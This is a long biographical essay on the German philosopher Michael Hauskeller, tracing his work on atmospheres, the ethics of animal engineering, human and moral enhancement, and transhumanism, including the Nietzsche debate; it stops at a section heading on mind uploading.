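# Michael Hauskeller: A Professional Biography

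## Training in Germany and the early books on perception, art and morality, to 2003

Michael Hauskeller is a German philosopher, born in Mönchengladbach in 1964 according to the library record *Hauskeller, Michael 1964-* in RelBib. He first wrote in German, on perception, art and ethics, and moved to Britain in 2003, according to his profile at The Conversation. At the University of Exeter he became an associate professor and head of the Department of Sociology, Philosophy and Anthropology, according to The Philosophical Salon's *About Michael Hauskeller*. He moved to the University of Liverpool as head of philosophy in January 2018 and is now a professor there and co-director of the Olaf Stapledon research centre, according to the university. English-speaking readers know him best as a critic of human enhancement, the use of biotechnology or other technology to improve human capacities beyond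 treating illness. In Jones (2018), in *Researcher in Focus*, he roughly defines it as the idea of improving the human condition by improving human nature. Much of his criticism concerns transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome the limits of their nature, including suffering, ageing and death.

His German titles of the 1990s cover neither subject. The University of Liverpool's *Research outputs* lists nine books that he wrote and four more that he edited or co-edited between 1994 and 2003, along with essays in eight of the nine volumes of the yearbook *Scheidewege* published from 1995 to 2003. His clearest working tie in those years was to Gernot Böhme, a philosopher at Darmstadt who shared his interest in atmospheres. Hauskeller contributed to a collection on the phenomenology of nature that Böhme co-edited in 1997. In 1998 he, Gregor Schiemann and Christoph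 Rehmann-Sutter edited *Naturerkenntnis und Natursein* (Knowing Nature and Being Nature), a volume dedicated to Böhme.

### Atmospheres

The word "atmosphere" comes from meteorology. It combines the Greek words for vapour and sphere, and it referred to the gas around the earth before eighteenth-century writers began to use it figuratively. A publisher's note credits Hermann Schmitz with bringing the topic into philosophy in 1969, in *Der Gefühlsraum* (The Space of Feeling). Schmitz was a professor at Kiel from 1971 to 1993 and founded a school called the New Phenomenology. In this philosophical sense, an atmosphere is the felt quality of a place or situation, which a person senses before noticing separate things in it.

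Schmitz's thesis is much stranger than everyday talk of a tense meeting or a cosy kitchen. He held that feelings are powers poured out into space without definite edges, and that people come under them, rather than states inside a mind. He thought European philosophy had gone badly wrong when it moved feelings into the mind, a process he called introjection and traced from Democritus and Plato to Kant, for whom pleasure and displeasure designate nothing in the object. Schmitz owed much here to Rudolf Otto's study of the numinous, the awe-inspiring character of the holy, and his first broad application of the concept was to the Greek gods.

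Slides from a panel at the University of Göttingen quote a definition in the same vocabulary. It compares feelings to the weather and to the pull that people feel when they have slipped and are falling or just catching themselves. The second comparison is more helpful because the body does not produce the pull of a fall, yet people can notice it only in their own bodies.

Schmitz's school calls phenomena that come and go like this half-things. In *Atmosphäre*, Hasse distinguishes them from ordinary things, which last without a break. Half-things can stop and start again, and it makes no sense to ask where they were in between. The standard example is wind, which drops and picks up again.

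The usual argument that atmospheres exist outside the person who feels them is that a person's mood can clash with their surroundings. Someone in low spirits who walks into a cheerful party notices the cheerfulness at once and feels worse because of it. The cheerfulness can hardly be a projection of the guest's own mood. This is decent evidence against crude projection, though a sceptic can reply that the guest quickly inferred the cheerfulness from people's faces and voices.

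Böhme took a more moderate line. He held that an atmosphere lies between the surroundings and the person. The environment as a whole produces it, and it affects how the person there feels. He often pointed out that the German verb *befinden* covers both how one feels and where one is. He wanted the concept for an ecological aesthetics of nature, but he was also interested in people who make atmospheres on purpose, and he treated the stage set as the model case. A set designer can produce gloom with light and sound, and so can an architect or a political party. One of Böhme's examples is the "cathedral of light" that Albert Speer staged for the Nazi party rally of 1936.

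Hauskeller's *Atmosphären erleben* (Experiencing Atmospheres) came out in 1995, the same year as Böhme's essays on the subject. Its subtitle describes it as philosophical investigations of sense perception, so the topic is wider than emotion. Another set of slides from the University of Göttingen lists definitions of atmosphere side by side. Schmitz's is a feeling poured out indefinitely into the distance. Hauskeller's is *gespürte Anwesenheit*, felt presence, and he also published an essay in 1995 called "The Experience of Presence". "Presence" covers more than recognised feelings such as dread and joy. It includes the nearness of another person in a dark room, or of the sea before it comes into view, which need not amount to any particular emotion. Hauskeller's definition is also more cautious than Schmitz's, because one can accept that people feel presences without accepting that feelings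 exist out in space whether or not anybody has them.

Hisayama (2011), who refers readers to the opening pages of Hauskeller's book for the history of research on atmospheres, discusses an everyday case that fits the formula well. A person at home feels that somebody is coming. Afterwards the person can look for the stimulus, such as a noise, a gust of wind or a gleam of light at the window, and assign it to the ear or the eye. Hisayama argues that in the experience itself the senses are mostly not yet distinct. The person first feels a vague agitation in the body, perhaps unease, and only later picks out separate items such as footsteps or the gate. If that is right, the textbook account, in which sensations come first and a mood is then added, has the order backwards, at least in some cases.

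About two decades later, Hauskeller returned to the concept of atmosphere in a chapter for *Atmosphären entwerfen* (Designing Atmospheres), a collection edited by the landscape architect Jürgen Weidinger. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Atmosphären Entwerfen*, the collection appeared in 2014 and examines whether there are principles for designing good atmospheres. The repository copy of the chapter, *Begriff und Wahrnehmung von Atmosphären* (Hauskeller, 2015), starts from the claim that every space we are in, natural or artificial, has an atmosphere. It follows that a designer cannot choose whether a square has an atmosphere, and that even the blandest waiting room has one.

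It also raises some difficulty for the earlier definition. If an atmosphere is a felt presence and every room has one, people must be feeling atmospheres all day, mostly without attending to them. That seems defensible, but it is far from Schmitz's idea of powers that seize a person. A concept that applies everywhere also needs further distinctions before it can explain why one street is oppressive and the next is not.

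### Art, beauty and the introductions

Much of what Hauskeller published in the 1990s was, broadly, teaching literature, and his subjects were fairly consistent. His first monograph (1994) was an introduction to Alfred North Whitehead, the British mathematician who became a metaphysician. Whitehead objected to what he called the bifurcation of nature, the division of the world between the colourless particles of physics and the colours, sounds and values that minds supposedly add. Schmitz's complaint about introjection comes from a different tradition but criticises something similar, so *Atmosphären erleben*, published a year after the Whitehead book, covers related ground.

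*Was das Schöne sei* (What the Beautiful Is), an anthology of classical texts from Plato to Adorno, also appeared in 1994. *Was ist Kunst?* (What Is Art?) followed in 1998 and covers positions in aesthetics from Plato to Arthur Danto. Danto is an awkward end point for an aesthetics based on perception. His best-known example is Andy Warhol's *Brillo Box*, which looks just like the supermarket carton, so whatever makes one of them art cannot be seen. Hauskeller continued to work on contemporary art starting from perception, and in 2002 he published an essay on "communicative art" in a collection about art and the new aesthetics. The essay's title puns on Jeff Koons.

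In his own chapter in the volume for Böhme, Hauskeller turned to a better test, natural beauty, and used landscape to examine whether beauty is an atmosphere. If it is, the beauty of a valley would be neither a property that a surveyor could list nor a hiker's private pleasure, and a road through the valley could destroy it without touching any single feature that people had admired. Hauskeller had already connected aesthetics with conservation in "Naturschutz für wen?" (Nature Conservation for Whom?, 1995), subtitled "Outlines of an Axiological Aesthetics", axiology being the theory of value.

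The two volumes of *Geschichte der Ethik* (History of Ethics) cover antiquity (1997) and the Middle Ages (1999). They stop before the modern period, when duty and the justification of rules became the main concerns of ethics. Ancient ethics began with the question of what sort of life is worth living, and Hauskeller's later description of himself is close to that approach. In his University of Liverpool profile, *Michael Hauskeller*, he says that working out what is permissible does not interest him much, and that people who argue about it are really arguing about who they want to be.

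*Vom Jammer des Lebens* (On the Misery of Life, 1998), on Schopenhauer's ethics, is the introduction that bears most directly on Hauskeller's later writing about morality. Schopenhauer thought Kant was wrong to base morality on commands of reason, because they move nobody to act. He argued that people act for others out of compassion, in which another person's suffering affects us almost as our own does, and he explained this by claiming that the separation between individuals is ultimately an illusion. It follows that moral argument can do little more than redirect a compassionate person who has the facts wrong, since it cannot make a cold person compassionate.

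Schopenhauer's position has a well-known difficulty. The compassionate person tries to relieve suffering, but Schopenhauer's highest ideal is to turn away from the will to live altogether, and suffering teaches people to do so. Relieving suffering therefore seems to take away a lesson that leads to salvation. The title of Hauskeller's 2003 essay in the *Schopenhauer-Jahrbuch* mentions learning through suffering and places Schopenhauer "between compassion and overcoming the world".

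### Seeing what is right

Hauskeller makes the step from perception to morality explicit in a lecture-length essay of 1996, "Sieh hin und du weißt: On the Aesthetic Foundations of Morality". "Aesthetic" here has its old Greek sense of "relating to perception". The main title, which means "Look and You Know", is a phrase of Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher of responsibility. Jonas was answering the standard objection, familiar since Hume, that no statement of fact ever yields an "ought". His counterexample was a newborn child, whose mere breathing puts a demand on those around it to take care of it. They see this demand by looking at the child, without inferring it from premises about infants.

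"Der unbedingte Ernst" (Unconditional Seriousness, 2002) returns to atmospheres and presents Schmitz as an heir of Hume. Hume had said that we feel morality rather than judge it. Schmitz agreed that norms get their hold from feeling, but for him feelings such as shame and indignation are atmospheres that seize a person with an authority the person cannot honestly dismiss. The difference matters if one worries that an ethics of feeling makes morality a matter of taste, because Schmitz can say that the feeling comes upon us from outside, while Hume has to appeal to sentiments that people happen to share. Whether Schmitz is entitled to say this depends on the argument about parties and moods, which is not conclusive.

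Hauskeller's opponent in applied ethics was Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher whose views on disabled infants had caused such protests in Germany in 1989 that organisers cancelled his lectures. Singer argues, roughly, that killing is wrong chiefly because of what it does to the one killed, and that only a being aware of itself as existing over time can prefer to go on living. He calls such beings "persons", a category that excludes newborn humans but may include some animals. For beings that are not persons, he was prepared to consider that a death could be compensated for by creating another being with an equally pleasant life. This is known as the replaceability argument.

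Hauskeller wrote a short piece on that argument in 1994 and a longer essay on Singer in 1995, about the prohibition of killing and the concept of the person. He called the essay "I prefer not to", the words Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story, uses to refuse one request after another, and eventually food. The title is apt because Singer ties the wrong of killing to the victim's preferences. Bartleby has almost none left, yet few readers would conclude that killing him matters less. Hauskeller stayed with the subject in "Zwischen Leben und Tod" (Between Life and Death, 1997), which is, according to its subtitle, against bioethical rationalism, and in a 2000 essay on what is wrong with killing a human being.

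Singer replies that strong reactions to particular cases may be left over from religion or evolution, and that a theory that only ever confirmed them would be useless. People once felt just as sure that slavery was acceptable. The dispute is then about whether to trust the argument or the reaction more when they conflict. Those on Hauskeller's side can point out that the argument's premises rest on intuitions too, since nobody has proved that pleasant experience is good or that preferences count.

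This is the background to his two books on moral theory, *Auf der Suche nach dem Guten* (In Search of the Good, 1999), subtitled "Paths and Wrong Turnings of Ethics", and *Versuch über die Grundlagen der Moral* (Essay on the Foundations of Morality, 2001). The search for foundations was unusually ambitious in Germany at that time. Karl-Otto Apel claimed to have an ultimate justification, which was that anyone who argues has already accepted certain norms of fair argument and cannot deny them without contradiction. Others started from self-interest. Peter Stemmer, whose book on acting for the benefit of others Hauskeller reviewed in 2002, derived morality from what it is rational for each of us to want. Both approaches have trouble with a newborn child's claim on us, which is about as clear as any claim there is. A newborn does not argue and has nothing to offer in a bargain, so both approaches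 can justify its claim only indirectly.

Rehmann-Sutter, who also co-edited the volume for Böhme, gave the earlier of the two books a six-page review in the journal *Ethica* (*M. Hauskeller*, 2000).

In 2002 Hauskeller put the matter more provocatively in *Scheidewege*, asking whether moral philosophy is a danger to morality. It could be, because students learn that a conviction is worth holding only if they can justify it, and then that every justification on offer is flawed. Some of them will conclude that their convictions are not worth holding. But if those convictions never rested on a justification, the students will have given them up for no good reason.

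Any such view is weakest when someone looks and does not see. Jonas can tell that person to look again, and Schopenhauer would say that nothing can be done. A rationalist has something more to offer, even if it seldom works. People who do see may also see different things, each with full conviction. An ethics based on perception therefore needs to explain how to tell moral insight from habit or prejudice, a problem Hauskeller soon had to face in practice.

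*Die Kunst der Wahrnehmung* (The Art of Perception, 2003), a collection he edited on the philosophy of sensory knowledge, includes his own chapter on how we perceive other people, whose title refers to the "unprovable dogma" that one's neighbour exists. Proof is again irrelevant, since nobody believes in the neighbour because of an argument. By then he had also begun to publish in English and to write about gene technology. Many people who looked at genetically altered animals felt that something was wrong but could not say what. A 2002 paper deals with the relation between ethics and aesthetics in moral judgements about gene technology, and a 2003 paper compares dignity with integrity.

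## Exeter: the integrity of living things and the ethics of human enhancement

Hauskeller was publishing from Exeter by 2005, and a 2011 paper lists him in the university's Department of Sociology and Philosophy. By about 2015, when he contributed to The Philosophical Salon, he headed the department, which had added anthropology to its name.

According to his University of Liverpool profile, Hauskeller began working on transhumanism and human enhancement in 2007. His earlier work on genetic engineering was mainly about animals, but it also touched on humans. In 2005 he published a paper called "Being Queasy About Reconstructing Animals" and reviewed *Liberal Eugenics*, Nicholas Agar's defence of letting parents choose their children's genes. Both subjects raise much the same question of whether anything bad has happened to a living being that was designed never to miss what it lacks.

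### Animals that do not mind

In its 1995 Banner Report, a committee advising the British agriculture ministry had no objection in principle to genetic modification but considered some uses wrong in themselves. Its example was a pig modified to be less sentient and responsive, so that it would move less and fatten faster. Because the change would not make the pig suffer, the committee needed another reason to object, and called it an attack on the animal's essential nature. In *Telos* (2005), Hauskeller asks whether that phrase means anything.

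"Telos" is Aristotle's word for the end towards which a living thing develops. Bernard Rollin, an American philosopher, had brought it back into animal ethics as "the pigness of the pig", but for him only the interests that follow from an animal's nature matter. He saw nothing wrong with removing a hen's drive to nest through engineering, so that it was content to lay in a cage. He thought it a duty if it were the only realistic way to reduce the hen's suffering. Michael W. Fox held instead that the telos itself is inviolable and that every transfer of genes between species violates it. Biologists found this absurd, and one of them, Maxine Singer, remarked that extinction is the only telos known to exist for a species.

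Hauskeller defends a position nearer to Fox's, but argues for it from Aristotle's account of how bodies are organised. One explains a wing by what it is for, and one explains the whole animal in the same way. The animal's good is the active life its body is built to lead, whether or not it feels deprived. Hauskeller supports this with human cases. We pity people who lead a dull, trivial life and do not mind, and we may pity them more for not minding. Most people would find it abhorrent to engineer a race of mentally deficient humans who were happy to be slaves. He sees no reason to react differently to a caged bird that no longer wants to fly: "We would then have killed the bird in it."

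Hauskeller argues that the good in question belongs to the individual animal. This is his answer to the objection that species change, so there is no fixed pig nature to violate. The hen without a nesting drive still has the body of a nesting bird, and the life it leads is not the one its body is made for.

Hauskeller's answer works well for the Banner pig, and even for a pig that cannot suffer. Such a pig still has a snout for rooting and legs for walking, so on Hauskeller's view it is missing a good even if it could never notice. But if the engineers removed the snout and legs too, the pig's body would no longer be suited to a life that the farmer denies it. Hauskeller has given up the idea of fixed species to accommodate Darwin, so he cannot easily say that this creature falls short of being a pig. His argument is therefore weaker against thorough redesign than against clumsy, partial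 redesign, even though thorough redesign would seem worse to most people.

Hauskeller could place the wrong in the attitude of the people who design a legless pig. "The Reification of Life" (2007) starts from the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan's claim that the fundamental wrong is a system that lets us view animals as our resources. This claim applies to the legless pig, but it makes the objection about us rather than about a harm to the pig.

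Hauskeller admits that it is circular to call an end good because an organism strives for it, and he concludes that granting living things a telos is "less a matter of fact than a matter of value". Rollin could therefore decline to grant it. Hauskeller replies that nobody has a proof that another person's good should matter to us either.

His edited volume *Ethik des Lebens* (Ethics of Life, 2006), on Albert Schweitzer as a philosopher, belongs to the same line of work. Schweitzer, a theologian who ran a hospital in Gabon, based ethics on reverence for everything that wills to live and refused to rank one life above another. Yet nobody can live without destroying other life. A doctor treating an infection, for example, kills microbes to help the patient. Hauskeller called his own chapter "Schweitzer's Dilemma". Anyone who thinks that every organism has a good of its own faces a version of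 this problem, because these goods constantly conflict and the concept of telos does not settle which should take priority.

### Disgust as evidence

Most people who dislike genetic engineering have never heard of telos. They just feel that something is wrong, and scientists tend to dismiss that feeling. In *Moral Disgust*, Hauskeller (2006) argues that the feeling often comes before any argument and alerts people to a wrong they would otherwise have overlooked. He argues that it can also show them that an act is wrong to a degree that established moral theory cannot account for. He adds that we can always, in principle, justify the disgust by explaining what disgusts us about the act.

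A later case suggests what he had in mind. In 2012 Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that killing a newborn is permissible wherever abortion would be. In his response, Hauskeller recalled Jonathan Swift's mock proposal for making use of the children of the poor, which shocked many of its first readers. He remarked that if a similar proposal appeared in a reputable journal today, nobody could be sure it was satire. Hauskeller had held since the 1990s that we see a newborn's claim on us just by looking. On that view, shock at Giubilini and Minerva's conclusion is itself a reason to suspect one of their premises.

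*Biotechnology and the Integrity of Life: Taking Public Fears Seriously* (2007) tries to explain why the public objects to biotechnology. According to the summary on PhilArchive, the objection puzzles many scientists because the technology promises great benefits and seems to harm animals no more than practices people rarely question. Hauskeller offers an explanation based on "biological integrity", the wholeness of a living being, which an intervention may violate even if the being does not suffer. If people are responding to that, their unease may be reasonable even though they describe it badly and have the risks wrong.

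The trouble with relying on disgust is that people have felt it, with complete conviction, at interracial marriage, homosexuality and the touch of someone from a lower caste. *Foul Behavior*, a paper in defence of disgust, traces it to an adaptation for avoiding disease and sets out the sceptics' case that it is unreliable and harmful in moral thought. It replies that the sceptics have not shown disgust to be any worse than other emotions involved in morality. This is fair, since anger can be misplaced too. But the reply gives disgust only the same standing as anger, and Hauskeller wants more. When disgust is supposed to reveal a wrong that no theory captures, there is very little to check it against.

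Hauskeller's argument depends mainly on his requirement that one should be able to explain the disgust. Someone disgusted by the senseless pig can explain that the animal no longer wants to do what its body is for, whereas someone disgusted by a mixed marriage can point only to the mixing. The disgust is therefore only as justified as the account of integrity behind it, and that account will not support every public fear. A maize plant with an added gene for insect resistance still grows and sets seed, so it is hard to see how its integrity has been harmed.

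### What would a better human be?

Advocates of human enhancement want to add something to people, whereas farm engineers take something away from animals, so Hauskeller needed another argument. In *Better Humans?* (2013), he argues that a change to a thing is an improvement only relative to a purpose. We know what a knife is for, so we know what a better knife is. We can also say that someone has become better at chess or at remembering names. But people disagree about what a human life is for, so improving a capacity does not necessarily make its owner a better human. Anomaly (2013), in *Review of Michael Hauskeller, Better Humans?*, summarizes this as the claim that there are no better people, only people who are better at certain tasks.

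A drug that made people forget less would help a medical student before an examination, but it would do much less for someone trying to get over a failed relationship, who might then recall every quarrel in detail. Doubling the dose would improve the student's memory further, but whether it improved the student's life would depend on what else the student wanted to do, including forgive people. Capacities also interfere with each other. Hauskeller's example is compassion, which could make a cheerful person less cheerful because there is so much suffering to notice.

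Defenders of enhancement reasonably reply that some capacities, such as health, memory and self-control, are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree that it is better to have them without agreeing about the purpose of life. Anomaly adds that a side effect does not necessarily make a change worse overall. Patients weigh side effects against benefits whenever they take medicine, and thoughtful defenders of enhancement already expect to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) begins with fitness routines, glasses and music lessons, all of which people choose without first needing a definition of the good human.

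This answer seems right to me about adults who choose for themselves, since they can drop the phrase "better human" and say only that they will be better off by their own standards.

 

Hauskeller's argument is stronger against a duty to enhance, which John Harris and Julian Savulescu have both defended, and against choices parents make for children who have no purposes yet. He had already contributed a German chapter, "The Moral Duty Not to Improve", to a 2009 collection that Savulescu co-edited.

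There is also some tension with *Telos*. If a hen has an end, a human presumably has one too, which would give us a standard for a good human after all. The two views are compatible if we can use a telos only to judge when a life falls short. A hen that nests is doing what hens do, and nesting twice as fast would not make it a better hen.

The sixth chapter applies this scepticism to radical life extension, which means lengthening human life far beyond its present span, possibly without limit. Hauskeller agrees with Epicurus that death is neither good nor bad if it is merely the absence of consciousness, but he denies that a much longer life would therefore be desirable. He argues that not everyone could abolish death in a crowded world with scarce resources, so the policy fails Kant's test of whether everyone could act on it. Anomaly replies that one can easily limit the principle to extending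 life only where resources allow. Anomaly takes more seriously the worry that new experiences would eventually run out, though many people would like the chance to find out, and Hauskeller concedes that they could always end their lives.

### Gifts without a giver

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, had a different objection to enhancement. In *What's Wrong with Enhancement* he grants that a doped athlete's success may not be the athlete's own, but he thinks the deeper danger is a "drive to mastery", the ambition to remake nature to suit our desires. He thinks this ambition makes people stop appreciating that their talents are gifts. Hauskeller (2011), in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, admits that this "doesn't sound like a conclusive argument at all" and then tries to repair it. He reworked the paper as *Being at home in the world*, a chapter of *Better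 Humans?*.

Leon Kass, who shares Sandel's doubts about enhancement, had pointed out that nature also gives us malaria and cancer. Hauskeller replies that not everything given is a gift. A gift has to be good, or at least seem good to the recipient, and nobody has a right to it. Recipients do not have to return it, but they ought to look after it and often want to pass something on. A healthy body therefore counts as a gift, but cancer normally does not.

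Arthur Caplan objected that a gift needs a giver, and nature is not one. Hauskeller thinks this misdescribes gratitude. People are grateful for their health or their children without having anyone in mind to thank, and he holds that this impersonal gratitude is the more basic kind, because someone who could not recognise that a good was undeserved would not recognise a favour either.

On this reading, enhancement harms the enhancers, who lose something that a good life needs, though it may not harm the person enhanced. Frances Kamm had objected that a bad motive does not make an act impermissible, and Hauskeller answers that Sandel is asking whether enhancement is wise, not whether it is allowed. He illustrates the loss with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who looks forward to becoming posthuman, a being developed from humans but with capacities so different that it no longer counts as one.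 Bostrom imagines music so good that Mozart would sound like Muzak beside it. Hauskeller argues that if Mozart is good only for want of something better, the same will be true of the posthuman music, so the exchange is pointless. Bostrom could reply that Mozart is good in himself and the new music is better, which is how most people already think about their favourite composers.

Allen Buchanan doubts that there will ever be a shortage of giftedness, because so much will always be beyond our control. Hauskeller replies that opportunities for gratitude may remain while people become less inclined to take them, but he offers no evidence for this psychological prediction. Vaccines and central heating have given people a great deal of control, and it is not obvious that this has made them less grateful. Anomaly objects that being glad to be alive is no guide to whether people should improve their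 lives, by education or by genes.

The strongest part of the paper concerns solidarity. People who think they owe their success entirely to themselves have less reason to help the unlucky. Kamm thought enhancement would leave fewer people needing help, but Hauskeller sees solidarity as part of what makes life worth living, not just a remedy for need. Danaher, in *Human Enhancement, Social Solidarity and the Distribution of Responsibility*, treats the solidarity argument as one of two prominent objections to enhancement and tries to strengthen it before responding.

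### Little Alex

Moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make people behave or feel more morally, might look like an exception to Hauskeller's doubts about "better", since a kinder person seems to be a better one. Ingmar Persson and Savulescu have argued since 2008 that we need it urgently, because evolution fitted human morality for small groups with primitive tools, and we now live among millions with the means to wipe out life on Earth. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they add that it is easier to harm than to benefit, so making people cleverer without making them more moral raises the danger.

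In *Better Humans?* Hauskeller doubts that the known drugs would make people morally better. Some of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Under oxytocin, proposers offer more and responders accept less. Hauskeller argues that if only some people took it, stingy people could exploit them. It is also unclear whether the responders have improved, since a player who rejects a stingy offer gives up money to enforce fairness. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a recent survey protocol, lists the lack of agreement about what counts as moral improvement among the main objections in the field.

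His better-known objection is about freedom. Alex, the narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, enjoys rape and violence until the state conditions him to feel sick at the thought of them. He stops hurting people, but many readers feel the treatment wronged him. Hauskeller named the problem after Alex in "The 'Little Alex' Problem", a 2013 article in *The Philosophers' Magazine*.

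Persson and Savulescu can fairly reply that Alex still wants to do harm and cannot, whereas they want people to care more about others and act accordingly. Decent people already find some acts unthinkable, and we don't call them unfree. Hauskeller partly anticipates this reply in *Better Humans?*, where he says we would lack freedom less because we could not do evil than because other people would have decided what evil is and programmed us to match. Anomaly replies that our biochemistry "engineers" our moral dispositions already, but a government might shape them deliberately, which biochemistry does not. Parents are a harder comparison, because they do try to shape their children's characters. Hauskeller needs to show why a drug differs from an upbringing, and the most likely difference is that children can argue with their parents.

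Persson and Savulescu answered him in "The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement" (2014), whose subtitle refers to "two cases". Hauskeller adapted their title for his 2016 reply in the same journal, "The Art of Misunderstanding Critics".

He then addressed the most awkward consequence of his view in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* (2017). If a treatment made evil impossible, anyone who regretted the lost freedom would have to compare a world without moral evil to one in which people are free to do evil and do it. Preferring the free world means holding that the bad can sometimes be better than the good. Hauskeller accepts and defends this claim, although it sounds like a contradiction.

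It sounds less paradoxical to say that the freedom is good and that the evil must be accepted to keep it. But then it matters who is harmed. Alex keeps his freedom, and the people he attacks suffer for it without having agreed to. Persson and Savulescu can make this objection forcefully, because the harm they fear is the end of civilisation. Hauskeller's side can reply that a state able to remove the capacity for evil could also remove the capacity to resist the state, and that societies already restrain violent people without altering what they are able to want.

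The dispute continued in *Moral Enhancement: Critical Perspectives* (2018), which Hauskeller edited with Lewis Coyne, a postgraduate teaching assistant at Exeter from 2015 to 2018, according to his PhilPeople page. Its papers discuss whether moral enhancement is possible and whether it is desirable. Proponents hope to use it to avert dangers such as catastrophic climate change.

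## Transhumanism, mind uploading and machine companions, 2009 to 2021

From 2009 Hauskeller also wrote about transhumanism as a whole, the much larger programme that includes moral bioenhancement. His University of Liverpool profile lists what he takes to be the key transhumanist ideas: human self-design, the end of all suffering, perfection, immortality and the complete defeat of nature. He writes there that he identified the "mythological status" of these ideas by following their history.

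### Old dreams of a better world

In *Mythologies of Transhumanism*, Hauskeller (2016) examines how far transhumanist arguments depend on the "narratives of meaning" around them, which are stories about what human beings are and what is worth wanting. Anyone who argues that we should abolish ageing because we soon can needs to establish whether a drug slows ageing, and also whether ageing is a disease or a normal part of a human life. Experiments can answer the first question, but the answer to the second comes from a story. The argument depends on that story even if all its forecasts come true, so an idea can be mythological in this sense without being false.

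Hauskeller laid the groundwork for his writing on transhumanism in "Making Sense of What We Are" (2009), subtitled as a mythological approach to human nature. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that "human" is primarily a *nomen dignitatis*, a name that confers dignity and implies a moral status, rather than a label for a kind of entity. This would explain why arguments about embryos, or about animals with some human cells, never seem to end, since two people can agree on all the biology and still disagree about whether to confer the name. Definitions of the human are therefore "persuasive". Defining humans as the animals that reason, for example, already ranks reasoning above everything else they do. If they are defined as the animals that overcome their limits, enhancement becomes the most human activity.

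"Prometheus Unbound", from the same year, is about who gets to speak for reason. Hauskeller observes that transhumanists see themselves as champions of enlightenment and accuse their opponents, whom they call "bioconservatives", of clinging to religious faith, old taboos and an unjustified idea of human nature. But if all definitions of the human are persuasive, transhumanists must be relying on one too. Hauskeller's short 2011 commentary is titled "Pro-Enhancement Essentialism".

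*Reinventing Cockaigne* (2012) goes further. Cockaigne was the medieval land of plenty, where roast geese flew into people's mouths and nobody worked or grew old. Hauskeller finds the same hopes in transhumanist writing and argues that the case for radical enhancement depends on them to persuade, which undermines the movement's claim to critical rationality. Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is a good example. Its posthuman author has "no blueprint for Utopia" to offer, only an assurance that life there is better than the reader can imagine, which is hard to weigh as evidence.

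Hauskeller can grant that people dreamed of flying long before they built aeroplanes, and that the story of Icarus was no argument against the Wright brothers. His complaint is that transhumanists use such dreams in place of evidence, and it applies only where they do. Someone could recommend a drug that modestly improved memory without invoking Cockaigne. The complaint also applies to bioconservatives, whose talk of gifts and givenness recalls older stories about paradise, and *Mythologies of Transhumanism* includes a chapter on their picture of the human. If everybody argues from within some story, Hauskeller cannot refute the transhumanist one, but only show what it leaves out or what people would have to give up to live in it. Drew Chastain reviewed the book in 2018 under the title "Leaving Well Enough Alone", and Hauskeller responded the same year with a piece on radical enhancement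 and the quest for a meaningful life.

Some writers hold that justice obliges us to "uplift" animals to a nearly human condition so that they can share our intellectual and cultural goods. "How to Become a Post-Dog" (2017) discusses the place of animals in transhumanism, and "Do Animals Have a Bad Life?" (2018) examines the assumption behind this supposed obligation, that an animal's life can never be as good as a human's. Bostrom had already imagined the result of uplifting in a story about Golden, an uploaded and cognitively enhanced retriever who appears on Larry King's talk show. Hauskeller thought that Golden could hardly count as a dog any longer. If so, uplifting would not give dogs a better life, because the beings enjoying it would no longer be dogs.

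### The quarrel over Nietzsche

Friedrich Nietzsche is an obvious candidate for an ancestor of transhumanism. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* he announced the *Übermensch*, or overhuman, and called man something to be overcome. Bostrom saw only surface similarities with transhumanism, but Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, argued that the overhuman and the posthuman are alike at a fundamental level. His article appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), and Hauskeller replied there the following year.

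Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, sided with Bostrom. Transhumanists want to make the world better, whereas Nietzsche thought nothing is truly better or worse, called John Stuart Mill a blockhead for believing in good and evil, and wrote that bettering humanity was the last thing he would promise. Bostrom says posthuman values can be our current ones, but Nietzsche wanted to overturn them, and his example of "a kind of overhuman" was Cesare Borgia. Transhumanists who hope to upload themselves locate the person in the mind, while Zarathustra's overhuman knows himself to be entirely body. Nietzsche also called personal immortality a big lie, partly because he thought most people too insignificant to deserve it.

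Hauskeller's most important point concerns eternal recurrence, the thought that everything will happen again exactly as it did. He takes the overhuman to be anyone strong enough to welcome this, including the pain, and to want nothing changed, whereas transhumanists want to change a great deal. The overhuman is not a future species, because such exceptional people have already existed.

In *Beyond Humanism*, Sorgner (2010) agreed with Hauskeller that Nietzsche attacked health, happiness and long life as the goals of the "last man", Zarathustra's figure of contented mediocrity. But he thought Hauskeller had overlooked the importance of self-overcoming, which is close to the Renaissance ideal of many-sided development that Bostrom admires. On immortality, Sorgner replied that Nietzsche rejected only the Christian afterlife and that most transhumanists want longer lives, not endless ones. He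 also asked how Nietzsche could call humans a link between animals and overhumans if he was not thinking of evolution. On this reading, Nietzsche disagreed with Darwin about whether organisms strive for survival or for power.

Nietzsche expected the overhuman to come about mainly through education. Sorgner argues that education and genetic enhancement are structurally analogous, since parents decide on both for a child too young to choose, and the effects of either can be lasting or reversible. He concludes that Nietzsche would probably have approved of technological means too. This is the weakest step, because even if the two practices deserve the same moral verdict from us, it does not follow that Nietzsche would have valued them for the same reason. The education he valued was hard on the pupil, whereas David Pearce, whom Hauskeller quotes, hopes for lifelong well-being as a basic right.

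Sorgner has a better answer on eternal recurrence, which he gives to another critic. He argues that someone who affirms a single moment, and through it the whole of life, has no reason to stop striving. This weakens the contrast between an overhuman who accepts everything and a posthuman who keeps improving, but some contrast remains, because the overhuman would also affirm the suffering that transhumanists hope to abolish.

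Hauskeller's reading of the two ideals seems the stronger one, though it leaves open whether Nietzsche influenced transhumanism. Max More, one of the movement's founders, argued in *The overhuman in the transhuman* that Nietzsche influenced it directly, and More is in a good position to know. Nietzsche could have inspired transhumanists even if he would have despised them. In *Transhumanist Nietzsche?*, Horvath and Lovász (2025) again find only superficial similarities.

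### Uploading the mind

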